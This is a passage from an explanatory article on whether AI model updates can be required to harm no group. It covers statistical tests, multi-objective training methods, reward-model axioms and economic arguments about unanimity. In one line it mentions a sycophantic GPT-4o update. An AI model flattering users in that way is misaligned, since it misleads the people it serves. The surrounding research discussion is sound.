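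Cacioli also used the Llama update to compare the index with the usual method of taking one answer per question. The usual method flagged 329 questions as changed, but 83 of them (25%) showed no reliable change over ten answers. It missed 179 (42%) of the 425 questions that had reliably changed. The paper's abstract wrongly gives 25% as the share of unchanged questions that were flagged as changed. The correct share is about 5%.

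Ten answers to a question are enough to detect large changes in accuracy but not small ones. A developer would need about 320 answers from each version to have a 90% chance of detecting a drop from 80% to 70% on a single question, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Confirming a Pareto improvement question by question is therefore impractical for most benchmarks.

### Twenty groups that all gain

A Pareto improvement is easier to confirm for groups of questions or people, but confirming it can still take far more data than developers usually collect. Suppose a model serves 20 separate groups, and an update raises its true accuracy from 80% to 82% in every one, which is a strict Pareto improvement. A developer tests the old model on 500 items from each group and the new model on another 500.

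In each group, the measured change has a standard error of

√(0.80 × 0.20/500 + 0.82 × 0.18/500) ≈ 0.025,

or 2.5 percentage points, which is larger than the true gain. The measured change is positive with a probability of about 79%. The groups are independent, so the probability that all 20 changes are positive is 0.79²⁰, which is less than 1%. On average, about four groups will appear to have lost.

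| Test items per group, for each model | Chance that one group shows a gain | Chance that all 20 do |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 79% | 0.9% |
| 1,000 | 87% | 7% |
| 2,000 | 95% | 33% |
| 5,000 | 99.5% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 99.98% | 99.7% |

At 500 items per group, a rule that rejects any update with a measured loss in any group would almost always reject this one. The average gain, by contrast, is easy to confirm, because the 10,000 items per model across all 20 groups give a standard error of about 0.55 points, less than a third of the two-point gain. To be similarly sure about each group, the developer needs 10,000 items per group, or 200,000 per model.

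Testing both models on the same items reduces the noise. If the new model gains a share f₊ of the answers and loses a share f₋, the standard error of the change in accuracy is

√[(f₊ + f₋ − (f₊ − f₋)²)/n].

Suppose 7% of answers flip from wrong to right and 5% from right to wrong, again a gain of two points. With 500 items the standard error is about 1.5 points, and the chance that all 20 groups show a gain rises to about 13%. Methods that reduce negative flips therefore also make a given gain easier to confirm, because fewer answers flip in either direction.

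By the same reasoning, the only drop among Sheng and Lu's 30 accuracy changes could easily be chance. On MMLU-Pro, the Llama update lost 277 answers and gained about 259, a net loss of about 18. If each changed answer were equally likely to be a loss or a gain, the two totals would typically differ by around 23. Some of the gains are no more certain. Qwen3's 1.2-point improvement on HumanEval is a net gain of two problems, with 17 gained and 15 lost.

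Noise can hide a real loss as well as produce a false one. If each model is tested on a separate set of 500 items, a group whose accuracy truly falls from 80% to 79% will still appear to gain about 35% of the time. Ignoring small measured losses would mean missing real ones more often.

### Requiring every group to pass

Medical researchers face a similar problem when they want to show that a cheaper or safer drug works about as well as the standard one. They can't prove that the difference is exactly zero, so before the trial they choose a *non-inferiority margin*, the largest loss they would accept. The new drug passes if the data rule out a loss larger than that. For a model update, the margin m plays the role of the tolerance, and a group passes if

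d − 1.645 × SE > −m,

where d is the measured change and SE its standard error. A group that truly loses m points or more has at most about a 5% chance of passing.

To confirm that no group has lost more than the margin, the developer can require every group to pass its own test at the 5% level. This procedure, called an *intersection–union test*, doesn't need the stricter threshold usually used to limit false alarms when testing many hypotheses. If some group has lost more than the margin, the developer can accept the update only if that group passes by mistake, and the chance of this is at most 5% however many groups there are.

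A good update is hard to confirm because it has to pass in every group. In the example with 20 groups, if the margin is one point and each model is tested on 500 separate items, the measured gain in a group has to exceed about three points. Each group then has a 33% chance of passing, and the chance that all 20 pass is practically zero. With 10,000 items, the chance that all 20 pass is above 99%.

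An update that leaves accuracy unchanged is harder to confirm as harmless than one that improves it for every group. If accuracy stays at 80% in all 20 groups, a developer needs to test each model on about 14,000 items per group to have a 90% chance of showing that no group lost two points or more. With a margin of one point, that rises to about 57,000 items, because halving the margin quadruples the sample needed. Seldonian algorithms, a family of training methods, build a statistical test for harm into the choice of model.

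A different test checks for evidence that an update helps some groups and harms others. Gail and Simon published it in 1985 to answer the same question about treatments in clinical trials. The test divides each group's measured change by its standard error and squares the result. It then adds up the squares separately for the groups that gained and the groups that lost, and takes the smaller sum. If that sum exceeds a critical value, the data show that the true effect is positive for some groups and negative for others.

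With two groups, the critical value is 2.71 at the 5% level. Suppose one group gains six points and the other loses three, each with a standard error of two. The sums are (6/2)² = 9 and (3/2)² = 2.25. The smaller sum is below 2.71, so the loss could be chance. If the second group had lost four points, its sum would be 4, above the critical value, and the test would detect a difference in sign.

Passing the Gail–Simon test is not evidence of a Pareto improvement, because the test's null hypothesis is that all the effects have the same sign, and with few data the test will usually fail to reject it. It is especially poor at detecting harm to one group among many, since the critical value rises with the number of groups, to about 18.7 for 20 groups. If only one of the 20 showed a loss, that loss would have to be about 4.3 standard errors to be detected, or nearly 11 points with 500 separate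 items per model. A non-inferiority test is better suited to a developer who has promised not to make anyone worse off, because its null hypothesis is that the update does harm.

### Harmless overall, harmful among men and among women

Even with unlimited data, an overall comparison can miss harm to groups. Hoessly (2026), in *Why Decision Curves Go Above or Below Treat-All and Treat-None*, gives the example of a medical model that predicts each patient's risk of some event. Doctors treat patients whose predicted risk is at least 50%. At this threshold, the harm of treating a patient who doesn't need it equals the benefit of treating one who does.

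The model assigns every patient a risk of either 80% or 20%. There are 50 men and 50 women.

| Group | Predicted risk | Patients | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 80% | 10 | 40% |
| Women | 80% | 40 | 90% |
| Men | 20% | 40 | 10% |
| Women | 20% | 10 | 60% |

Overall, the model is well calibrated. Of the 50 patients with a predicted risk of 80%, 40 are expected to have the event (4 men and 36 women), which is exactly 80%. The figures for a predicted risk of 20% also match. But the ten men doctors treat have a true risk of only 40%, so treating them does more harm than good. The ten women doctors leave untreated have a true risk of 60% and should have had treatment.

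The next table compares the model with two simple policies, treating nobody and treating everybody. It gives the expected number of treated patients who needed treatment, minus the number who didn't.

| | Treat nobody | Treat everybody | Follow the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0 | −34 | −2 |
| Women | 0 | +34 | +32 |
| All patients | 0 | 0 | +30 |

For the whole population, the model is far better than treating everybody or treating nobody. But it is worse than treating nobody among men, and worse than treating everybody among women. Hoessly therefore calls it harmful within both groups, although it is harmless overall.

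The harm to men and the harm to women come from comparisons with different policies. Compared with any single previous policy, a model can't harm both groups and still help on average, because the total is the sum of the two groups' outcomes. If the hospital previously treated nobody, the model harms men and helps women, and if it treated everybody, the reverse is true. If it treated all women and no men, the model harms both groups, and the total falls from 34 to 30. Whether the model is a Pareto improvement therefore depends on how the hospital treated each group before.

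## Methods that require every objective or person to gain

Developers can apply a no-loss condition to each training step, to the choice of which answers to make more likely, or to the finished model before release. Some guarantees hold only for a very small step or only on the training data, while others extend to new data.

### Gradient methods for language models

MGDA, which steps against the shortest weighted average of the gradients, favors the objective with the smallest gradient. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, try to correct this. Their method, GAPO, replaces each gradient gᵢ with

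gᵢ / |gᵢ|^p

and then finds the shortest average. They test p = 1 and p = 2. A small step then improves each objective that has positive weight in the average in proportion to |gᵢ|^p.

In the earlier example with gradients (10, 0) and (−1, 1), p = 1 gives the rescaling under which both losses fell at 38% of their best rates. With p = 2, the first loss falls at 64% of its best rate and the second at 9%. These are MGDA's figures reversed, so p = 2 favors large gradients as much as MGDA favors small ones.

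GAPO's guarantee holds to first order and for exact gradients of all the weights. Storing a full gradient for every objective takes too much memory in a large model, so in practice GAPO uses only the last layer's gradients. The gradients of two objectives can agree in that layer and conflict in others, so the guarantee doesn't cover this approximation.

The table shows average scores for Mistral-7B on one set of test prompts. The scores come from the same two reward models that the researchers used in training.

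| Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 2.33 | 1.78 |
| Helpfulness only | 9.52 | −11.77 |
| Harmlessness only | −7.21 | 13.05 |
| Safe RLHF | 5.02 | 1.83 |
| Fast RL | 6.93 | 6.08 |
| MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 |
| GAPO, p = 1 | 7.48 | 7.92 |
| GAPO, p = 2 | 7.67 | 6.81 |

All five methods that train on both objectives produced a strict Pareto improvement over the starting model on these scores. Fast RL did about as well as MGDA, although it only reweights the two rewards and doesn't look for a common descent direction. Joint gains therefore seem to have been fairly easy to find here. The result for Safe RLHF, which maximizes helpfulness subject to a limit on harm, depends on the measure. Its harmlessness score rose by 0.05, but the share of harmless answers fell from 69.2% to 68.4%.

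*Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025) avoids computing a gradient for each objective. Its method, PAMA, uses *advantages*, which measure how much better an answer scored than expected. PAMA sets negative advantages to zero and picks the objective weights that make the weighted average of the advantages as small as possible. If an answer has an advantage of 2 for humor and 0.5 for length, all the weight goes to length. If either advantage is zero, training doesn't reinforce the answer, which makes the method close to a unanimity rule for a single answer.

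He and Maghsudi prove that PAMA converges to a Pareto stationary point, but their proof represents the model's behavior by a single probability. Every objective's gradient is then a multiple of the same vector, and because PAMA removes negative advantages, no two gradients can point in opposite directions. A real model gives probabilities to a huge number of answers, and objectives conflict by favoring different ones. The proof doesn't cover these conflicts, which PAMA is supposed to resolve.

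In experiments, PAMA raised both rewards in three models with 125 million to 7 billion weights, although one of the two rewards was always for longer text, which is easy to produce. When He and Maghsudi used an approximate version of MGDA to train GPT-2 XL for humor and length, both rewards fell. MGDA's guarantee doesn't rule this out, because it covers only small steps along exact gradients.

Chen and colleagues' method, RACO, which improved both the quality and the brevity of summaries, gives more influence to the developer's priorities. It starts from g₀, the average of the gradients under the developer's weights. Among the directions within c|g₀| of g₀, where c is less than 1, it picks the one that makes the smallest gain on any objective as large as possible.

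That correction can be too small to keep every loss from rising. In the example with gradients (10, 0) and (−1, 1), a step against the plain average of the gradients raises the second loss by 0.88 per unit of distance. With c = 0.4, the value Chen and colleagues used for instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models, RACO's step still raises it by 0.39. With c = 0.8, which they used for two base models, both losses fall.

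RACO's convergence theorem doesn't rule out such losses either. Under the theorem, training approaches points where the gradient of the weighted loss is zero, as it does with ordinary scalarization. RACO also caps each objective's share of the correction at the weight the developer gave it, which can reduce the protection for a low-priority objective. In a test with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, however, the cap improved results for both objectives.

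Chen and colleagues also trained four models to be helpful and harmless. With equal weights on the two objectives, GPT-5.1 as judge preferred RACO's answers in five of eight comparisons against two other methods, and RACO's win rates ranged from 47% to 71%. These comparisons are between trained models, so they don't show whether any of the updates made the starting model worse.

### Changing only the weights on which all gradients agree

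A stricter rule checks the gradients one weight at a time. *Learning explanations that are hard to vary* (2020) describes the *AND-mask*, which changes a weight only if its gradient has the same sign in every *environment* (a source of data, such as one hospital). The purpose is to learn patterns that hold in every environment. If training averages the gradients instead, a pattern that helps in only one can still change the weights.

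Let gᵢⱼ be the gradient of environment i's loss for weight j, and let ḡⱼ be the average over environments. A step against ḡ, restricted to the weights where all signs agree, changes loss i by approximately

−η (gᵢ₁ḡ₁ + gᵢ₂ḡ₂ + … ).

Every product in the sum is positive, so every loss falls to first order. Rescaling the step separately for each weight, as some optimizers do, can break MGDA's guarantee, but it leaves these products positive. However, optimizers such as Adam also use gradients from earlier steps, which may no longer agree with the current ones.

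The rule blocks many steps that would improve every objective. With gradients (10, 0) and (−1, 1), it allows no change at all, because the signs differ for the first weight and one gradient is zero for the second. If signs were random, the gradients of 20 objectives would all have the same sign for only one weight in 524,288. In a model with four billion weights, the rule would then allow changes to only about 7,600, even though a common descent direction would certainly exist.

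*SAND-mask* (2021) addresses the risk that training gets stuck in such "deadzones". It also accounts for whether the gradients are similar in size and allows a lower agreement threshold. But if only nine of ten environments have to agree, the update can harm the tenth. The 2020 paper itself calls the AND-mask "unlikely to be a practical algorithm for all applications".

### Whether a weighted average does as well

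Most of these methods take more computation than ordinary training because they need a separate gradient for each objective. In 2022, two teams tested whether the extra computation was worthwhile.

Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, trained models to translate from English into two other languages. For each pair of languages, they trained 54 models by scalarization, using nine data mixtures and six learning rates, and plotted the best trade-offs. MGDA, PCGrad and three other specialized methods never beat these trade-offs.

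With French and Romanian, the test results showed no trade-off. A mixture of roughly 30% and 70% gave the best scores in both languages, and only scalarization reached it. The specialized methods kept the weights nearly equal and did significantly worse. Xin and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to overfitting on Romanian, which had only about 610,000 training examples, compared with 41 million for French.

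Computing separate gradients also cut training speed from about 12 steps per second to 5. When Xin and colleagues instead used that time to train a model with 187 million weights rather than 120 million, the whole Pareto front for French and Chinese improved.

Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, minimized the plain sum of the losses without tuning the weights, and added standard techniques against overfitting. No specialized method consistently beat this on three image datasets or on simulated robot tasks. With 50 robot tasks, a run with the plain sum took about 15 hours, while MGDA and PCGrad took more than a week. Kurin and colleagues acknowledge that the plain sum may do worse in some settings, and that more tuning might help some of the specialized methods.

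Specialized methods such as MGDA may work partly by stopping early. MGDA stops at any Pareto stationary point, even where the sum of the losses could still fall a long way. That is a drawback for a developer who wants the best average, but a developer who won't let any objective get worse might want training to stop there.

Both teams compared finished models with one another and didn't check whether any of them beat an earlier model, already in use, on every objective. Scalarization can miss such an improvement. Suppose the current model has losses of (7, 7) on two objectives, and the only alternatives have losses of (6, 6), (0, 10) and (10, 0). Only the first alternative is a Pareto improvement, but no weighted average selects it, because its weighted loss is always 6 and at least one of the other two always has a weighted loss of 5 or less.

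Hu and colleagues note that scalarization can reach the whole Pareto front if the achievable losses form a convex set (one without dents). Neural networks' losses may not form such a set, but *AutoScale* (2025) cites large experiments in which scalarization did as well as other methods or better. According to that paper, the main difficulty is finding good weights for the losses without much compute. Xin and colleagues needed dozens of training runs for each pair of languages.

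*Exploring the Potential of Multi-objective Optimization for Single-task Model Learning* (2026) argues that a temporary rise in one loss can be acceptable. This is a good argument against checking every step, because users receive only the finished model and are not affected by a rise that training later reverses.

RACO's results are the best evidence here for the specialized methods. Chen and colleagues compared it with ordinary weighted training at five weightings, and RACO had the better Pareto front for quality and brevity on both Qwen and Llama. A more thorough search of the baseline's settings might narrow the gap. Xin and colleagues found that testing only a few learning rates caused six to seven times as much variation in results as changing the random seed, so a poorly tuned baseline can easily make a new method look better than it is.

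### Moving probability only where all rankings agree

Gradient methods need a numerical loss or reward for each objective, but *Stochastically Dominant Preference Optimization* (Farajzadeh, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) uses only people's rankings. SDPO samples a batch of outputs from the current model and has each person rank them. It then goes through the people in random order. For each person, it finds the outputs that everyone ranks below that person's favorite and moves those outputs' probability to the favorite. Finally, it trains the model toward the new probabilities.

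Each of these moves replaces an output with one that everyone prefers, so it can't lower anyone's expected reward. In the earlier example about sleep advice, SDPO would drop the guide that contains an error and then stop without trying the compromise answer.

The researchers tested SDPO on Point Bot, a simulated robot that moves across a flat surface to a goal. Two simulated rankers preferred short paths, but only one also preferred paths that avoided certain gray regions. The starting policy imitated demonstrations that reflected both preferences. Gains are measured in standard deviations of the starting policy's reward.

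| Method | Gain for ranker 1 | Gain for ranker 2 | Dominance for ranker 1 | Dominance for ranker 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | +0.84 | −0.40 | 79.0% | 36.4% |
| Self-play preference optimization | +1.80 | −0.22 | 100.0% | 41.0% |
| SDPO | +0.62 | +0.44 | 100.0% | 98.8% |

To measure dominance, the researchers took 100 new paths and 100 old ones and counted how many they could pair up so that the ranker preferred the new path in each pair. Only SDPO helped both rankers. The reward-model baseline harmed ranker 2 because it maximized a weighted combination of the two rewards. It had access to the rankers' true rewards, so the harm didn't come from misjudging what ranker 2 wanted.

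SDPO's guarantee applies to the target probabilities for the outputs that people ranked. The trained network only approximates those targets and also produces outputs that nobody has ranked, so the guarantee doesn't extend to new data. The 98.8% figure for ranker 2 is very close to full dominance, but it is a test result that the theorem doesn't guarantee.

Results from two rankers and a toy navigation task are also weak evidence about chatbots with many users, because dominated answers become rarer as people are added. If two people ranked eight answers independently and at random, on average about five would be dominated, meaning both people ranked them below the same other answer, so SDPO would have plenty of probability to move. With ten people, only about one batch in 18 would contain an answer that all ten ranked below the same other answer, though real people agree more often than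 random rankings do.

### Returning no update unless every test passes

None of the methods described so far guarantees that a finished model will do well on new data. A developer can get such a guarantee by testing the model on data not used in training and keeping the old model if the evidence isn't strong enough.

Philip Thomas and colleagues proposed a general form of this idea in 2019. They called it a *Seldonian algorithm*, after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. The user defines one or more kinds of unacceptable behavior and, for each of them, the highest acceptable probability δ that the algorithm returns a model that behaves that way. A typical Seldonian algorithm has three steps:

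1. Split the data into two parts.
2. Use one part to train a candidate model that seems likely to pass the test.
3. Use the other part to compute a cautious estimate for each constraint. Return the candidate if it passes all of them, and otherwise return "no solution found".

The user can require a Pareto improvement by constraining the new model's true score on each objective to be at least as high as the old model's. For each objective, the probability of returning a model that lowers the score is then at most δ. This guarantee holds for new data if they come from the same source as the test data and the statistical assumptions behind the estimates are correct. It doesn't depend on how the developer trained the candidate model, so any of the gradient methods could be used to train it.

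A Seldonian algorithm could satisfy its guarantee by never returning a model, so it matters how often it returns one. In Thomas and colleagues' experiments, which included predicting students' grades, the algorithms often returned no model when data were scarce, but did so less often as the data grew. The share of runs that return a model is close to a direct measure of how often a developer can certify an acceptable update, but it depends on the task, the constraints and the size of the true gain.

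The update in the earlier example raises accuracy from 80% to 82% in all 20 groups. With no tolerance and a δ of 5%, a test with 5,000 separate items per group for each model would return this update about 2% of the time. This rises to 60% with 10,000 items and 99% with 20,000.

If an update leaves one objective exactly unchanged, an acceptance test without a tolerance passes it at most about 5% of the time, however large the sample. This is because the update lies on the boundary of what the test must reject. Such tests can therefore certify strict Pareto improvements but not, in general, weak ones. A developer who wants to accept weak ones needs a tolerance above zero.

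*Safe policy improvement* is a related approach in reinforcement learning for a developer who has records of what an old policy did and wants a better policy without experimenting on anyone. One method departs from the old policy only where the records contain enough examples of an action. In 2021, Harsh Satija and colleagues extended this to several objectives and required that, with high probability, the new policy do at least as well as the old one on each. They tested the method on a simulated grid world and on hospital records of sepsis treatment.

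This guarantee applies to the real environment as well as the records. But the method depends on counting how often each action was taken in each situation, which is hard for a chatbot because long conversations rarely repeat word for word.

### Reward models that reverse a unanimous preference

In social choice theory, the study of how groups make decisions, the *Pareto principle* requires a group to rank one option above another if everyone in the group prefers it. This is weaker than a unanimity rule for updates because it doesn't restrict how the group ranks options on which people disagree. Every standard voting method satisfies the principle, but *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proved that common ways of training reward models can violate it.

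Their result concerns *linear* reward models, which describe each answer by a list of features x and give it the reward θ·x. Training compares answers in pairs. Each time a person prefers answer a to answer b, the usual loss adds

log(1 + e^(r(b) − r(a))),

where r is the reward. The proof covers this loss and a wide range of other convex losses. It allows everyone to rank every answer without mistakes, so noise and missing data aren't to blame.

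Ge and colleagues' proof uses six answers, but Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) note in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that four are enough. In the following example, two-thirds of people value the two features at 1 and 3, and the rest value them at −1 and 0.

| Answer | Features | Value to two-thirds | Value to one-third | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 5 | −2 | 0.867 |
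| B | (1, 1) | 4 | −1 | 0.538 |
| C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | (−0.01, 0.01) | 0.02 | 0.01 | −0.001 |

Everyone prefers D to C, but the reward that minimizes the loss ranks C above D. The two groups disagree about the other five pairs, and those disagreements largely determine θ, which is about (0.33, 0.21). C and D are so similar that their comparison has little effect on the loss. Training a chatbot to maximize this reward could therefore replace D with C and make everyone slightly worse off.

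With only a few adjustable numbers, the reward model can't correct the order of C and D without fitting the other pairs less well. Ge and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the same loss satisfies the Pareto principle when the model can give every answer its own reward. But a reward model has to score answers that nobody has rated, so it needs a rule connecting features to rewards.

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that violations remain possible with more flexible rules, including polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks with one hidden layer. Their construction for polynomials needs more answers as the degree rises, but the 112 needed for degree 10 are still few compared with a real dataset. These are worst cases with carefully placed answers, and the proofs don't show how often violations occur in practice.

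Choosing the data differently can help. Hollender and Kraiczy show that, for linear rewards and under some further assumptions, training satisfies the Pareto principle if the differences between compared answers are all the same length and point in every direction equally often. In the example above, the comparison between C and D would then count as much as any other. The guarantee also covers answers outside the training data, but real datasets are unlikely to be so evenly spread.

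Ge and colleagues replace the loss with a voting rule. They score each answer by how many others it beats in a majority vote, then rank the answers from the top down. At each position, they choose the highest-scoring answer that a linear reward can place there without reversing a unanimous preference. They need this unanimity condition because, as they prove, any linear rule that uses only majority preferences can violate the Pareto principle. Their method satisfies the principle for the answers that people ranked, but the guarantee doesn't extend to new ones.

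The voting rule also assumes that a linear reward could reproduce each person's ranking. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, drop this assumption and let each answer's reward depart from the linear formula by its own amount. This always makes it possible to respect unanimous preferences in the training data, but new answers have no such adjustment. For those, the researchers train a linear reward to violate as few preferences as possible. On a dataset of human preferences, it had 16% fewer violations than a reward trained with the usual loss. That figure combines unanimous and majority preferences, so it doesn't show how many of the unanimous ones the method restored. The paper also identifies an incorrect value in Ge and colleagues' proof, which is easy to correct without changing the theorem.

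Even a reward model that always satisfies the Pareto principle can lead to updates that harm people. In the example, correcting the order of C and D would still leave A with the highest reward. A chatbot trained on that reward would move from D toward A. Two-thirds of people would welcome this change, but the other third would rank A last. Hollender and Kraiczy consider the Pareto principle more useful when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and honesty, than when they are many people, who seldom all agree.

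## What a unanimity rule costs when acceptable updates are rare

A unanimity rule gives every objective, group or person a veto over updates. The case for adopting one has four premises:

1. Updates that harm nobody come along often enough for the model to keep improving.
2. The current model is a fair point from which to measure losses.
3. Somebody notices a loss when there is one.
4. People report their gains and losses truthfully.

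If all four premises hold, the model improves and nobody is made worse off. Economists have debated similar premises since 1896, when Knut Wicksell of Sweden proposed that parliaments approve each item of public spending unanimously, together with the taxes to pay for it.

### Whether enough updates pass

Wicksell thought useful projects could still pass under a unanimity rule. Thomas (2023), in *Knut Wicksell*, quotes his argument that if a project is worth more than it costs, the cost can always be divided so that everyone is better off. On his view, if no division wins unanimous approval, the project wasn't worth its cost. He even expected governments to do more under this rule, because people would stop opposing useful projects once they knew they would never pay more than they had agreed to.

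The argument that a developer loses nothing of value when someone vetoes an update depends on being able to redistribute the losses. A parliament can shift taxes between groups until everyone gains, but a developer usually can't shift accuracy from the users who gained to the users who lost.

The cost of a failed attempt also matters. In Dymkiewicz and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, probably between 1.7% and 68% of updates avoided a one-point loss on all 43 other scores. At that rate, a developer would need between 1.5 and 59 attempts, on average, for each acceptable update. That may be affordable for a small LoRA run with 270 training examples, but not for a new version of a large model.

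In the chapter *The Rule of Unanimity* of their classic book *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argue that a rational person would always choose unanimity if reaching agreement took no time or effort, since no other rule fully protects people from harmful group decisions. In the next chapter, *The Costs of Decision-Making*, they explain that agreement is hard to reach because any member can block the whole joint gain, which gives each a reason to hold out for a larger share. Bargaining also takes more time and effort as the group grows.

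Buchanan and Tullock think that people could unanimously agree to make some decisions by majority vote. Someone is better off giving up their veto if they expect to gain more from the decisions that go their way than they lose from the others. A user who gains three points from most updates and loses one point from a few could also be better off without a veto, but a user with uncommon needs who loses every time would not be.

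Acceptable options can also exist without coming to a vote. Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, had copies of a language model represent three groups. One representative chose a plan, all three voted on it, and each group received a fallback payoff if the plan failed. In each of 12 games with conflicting interests, exactly one of the eight plans helped everyone. GPT-4.1 played each game twice under majority rule and twice under unanimity. Majority rule passed 15 of 24 offers, each at one group's expense, while unanimity passed only two of 24, both of which helped everyone.

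Unanimity still protected the worst-off group. Across these games and six others without conflict, the lowest of the three payoffs averaged 5.1 points higher under unanimity, on a scale of 0 to 100.

A Qwen model played a further 60 games under unanimity. Two of the four plans helped everyone, and the group at risk of losing always asked for one of them, but only six games ended in agreement on either plan. That number rose to 31 when the proposer could see how many groups each plan would help. A proposer choosing at random would have proposed one of the two plans half the time.

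These games had known payoffs and a short list of plans, and developers have neither. But the games show why the number of updates that pass a vote is a poor estimate of how many acceptable updates exist. A developer could probably find more acceptable updates by comparing candidates group by group before choosing one, and by letting the groups that stand to lose suggest alternatives.

### Whether the current model is a fair starting point

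People have built habits and software around the model they already use, which is a good reason to measure losses relative to that model. Doing so also avoids weighing one person's gain against another's loss. Hicks (1939), in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, saw no unambiguous way to make that comparison, but thought a change that benefits some people and harms nobody is an improvement from any point of view.

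A unanimity rule can preserve a model that already treats some people badly. In Martinez and colleagues' hospital study, the ordinary model was wrong about most of the patients who died. The Pareto-fair model was right about most of them, but a unanimity rule would reject the switch because it was less accurate for survivors. According to Thomas, Wicksell combined his unanimity rule with a proposal for confiscatory inheritance taxes, so that people would start with more equal opportunities.

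The starting point also limits where the model can end up. Hicks notes that from a given start, several optimal arrangements can usually be reached without harming anyone, but many others can't. The process is therefore *path dependent*, meaning its result depends on where it began and what happened along the way.

Imagine a graph with group A's score on the horizontal axis and group B's on the vertical axis. Suppose a model can reach any point within 85 units of the origin, so the Pareto front is a quarter circle. The current model is at (30, 30), and the developer has two candidate updates, P and Q.

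| Model | Group A | Group B | Part of the front reachable without a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 30 | 30 | (30, 79.5) to (79.5, 30) |
| P | 60 | 36 | (60, 60.2) to (77, 36) |
| Q | 36 | 60 | (36, 77) to (60.2, 60) |

Both updates help both groups, but whichever comes first rules out the other. For example, group A would lose 24 points if the model moved from P to Q. Suppose the developer adopts P and then finds an update that leads to (75, 40). Both groups approve, and the process stops because the model is on the Pareto front. If Q had come first, a similar second update could have led to (40, 75). Group B could therefore end up with 40 or 75 depending on which update came first, even though neither group loses points at any step.

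A developer who controls the order of updates can therefore favor one group without breaking the rule. In this example, waiting for a balanced update to about (60, 60) would have avoided the problem, but a rule applied to one update at a time gives no reason to wait.

### Whether anyone notices the loss

People who hold a veto can use knowledge that the developer lacks. Some expert testers had doubts about OpenAI's sycophantic version of GPT-4o, and they might have stopped the update if they had held a veto.

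But people can veto only the harm they know about. O'Hare (2026) examined this problem in *Owned Edits to a Shared Decision Rule* by simulating organizations that share a small neural network. The network applies a published rule, such as a voltage limit for electronic parts in spacecraft. Each organization has private test records that show where the rule is wrong, and the organizations vote on proposed edits to the network.

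The unanimity rule blocked some correct updates and passed one that did no net good. When some of the records contained errors, a party that was wrong vetoed the correct fix in 32 of 200 random cases. When two parties' needs conflicted, the only new limit that all three parties accepted extended into a range where one of them had no records. That limit broke as many inputs as it fixed, and none of the parties could see the damage.

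Majority voting had different problems. An edit that harmed one party passed with the votes of the two parties it didn't affect. When two parties wanted opposite corrections, each correction passed in turn, so the result depended on which was proposed last.

This is a synthetic test by one author, who proposes an alternative to voting, so the rates are weak evidence about real organizations. But the same unanimous mistake could happen elsewhere, because a group that tests an update on its own data can't detect harm in cases the data don't cover. Adding voters whose data have the same gap doesn't help.

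O'Hare's alternative is a neutral body that tests each edit on cases no party chose. O'Hare acknowledges knowing of no application for which such a set of cases exists. Another version let a veto stand only if an independent laboratory confirmed the disputed cases. That resolved the conflicts, but the simulated laboratory was always right, so the test couldn't show how well a real one would do.

### Whether people report losses truthfully

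With a single final vote, honesty is in everyone's interest. Someone who falsely claims that an update would hurt them loses its benefit, and someone who hides a loss still suffers it. In the two sets of 60 Qwen games, Ali found that all 75 offers that helped everyone passed, and that the group at risk vetoed all 165 offers that would have harmed it.

But Ali's representatives voted on one offer and could not bargain for a better one. Developers release updates repeatedly, so a group that would gain a little from one update may veto it, hoping to gain more from the next. Buchanan and Tullock expected people to hide their true preferences for this reason.

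Votes can also reveal private information. In one of O'Hare's simulations, a party made nine proposals, watched how a competitor voted, and estimated the competitor's private limit at 37. The true value was 38. A company with valuable test data may therefore have good reason not to vote honestly.

An update based on a false report can still pass a rule against losses. In another simulation, a party submitted a false value for its own exception to the shared rule. Every company's veto test accepted the edit because it was still better than no change. The party's decisions remained wrong on 823,770 of its own inputs, or 0.65%, and nobody else could tell. The veto tests compare an update with the previous model, so they can't show that a better update was available.

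### Small tolerated losses add up

The simplest way to accept more updates is to ignore small losses, but these losses can add up if the developer compares each model only with the previous one.

Medical researchers call this problem *bio-creep*, and it can occur when each new treatment only has to be about as good as the last. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* illustrates it with four successive treatments that are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% less effective than the original standard. Flawed comparisons make it worse. If a tenth of participants switch to the other treatment, the chance of wrongly accepting an inferior one can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. An online comparison of two chatbots could have the same flaw if some users see both.

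The problem also arises with medical software. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) reports simulations in which bio-creep occurred regularly under approval policies without guaranteed error rates. Two policies with such guarantees controlled it and had little effect on the approval of good updates. However, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that such guarantees assume the data distribution stays the same. Patients and medical practice change over time, and so do the questions and requests people bring to chatbots.

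A score can drift downward even if the rule allows no decline. If a test wrongly passes 5% of the updates that lower the score by one point, and a developer submits 100 such updates, about five will pass and the score will fall by about five points.

For migraine drugs, *A victim of its own progress* recommends basing the acceptable loss on the original placebo-controlled trials as well as the latest comparison. A developer can similarly compare every update with one fixed earlier model. This limits the total loss but doesn't protect later gains. If a score has risen ten points since that model, an update could erase all ten and still pass. Comparing with the highest score so far would protect the gain, but that score is likely to be partly luck.

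### Combining updates

Two updates that each fail a unanimity rule can pass it when combined. Suppose one changes the scores of two groups by (+3, −1) and the other by (−1, +3). Each lowers one group's score, but if their effects add, the combination raises both scores by two points.

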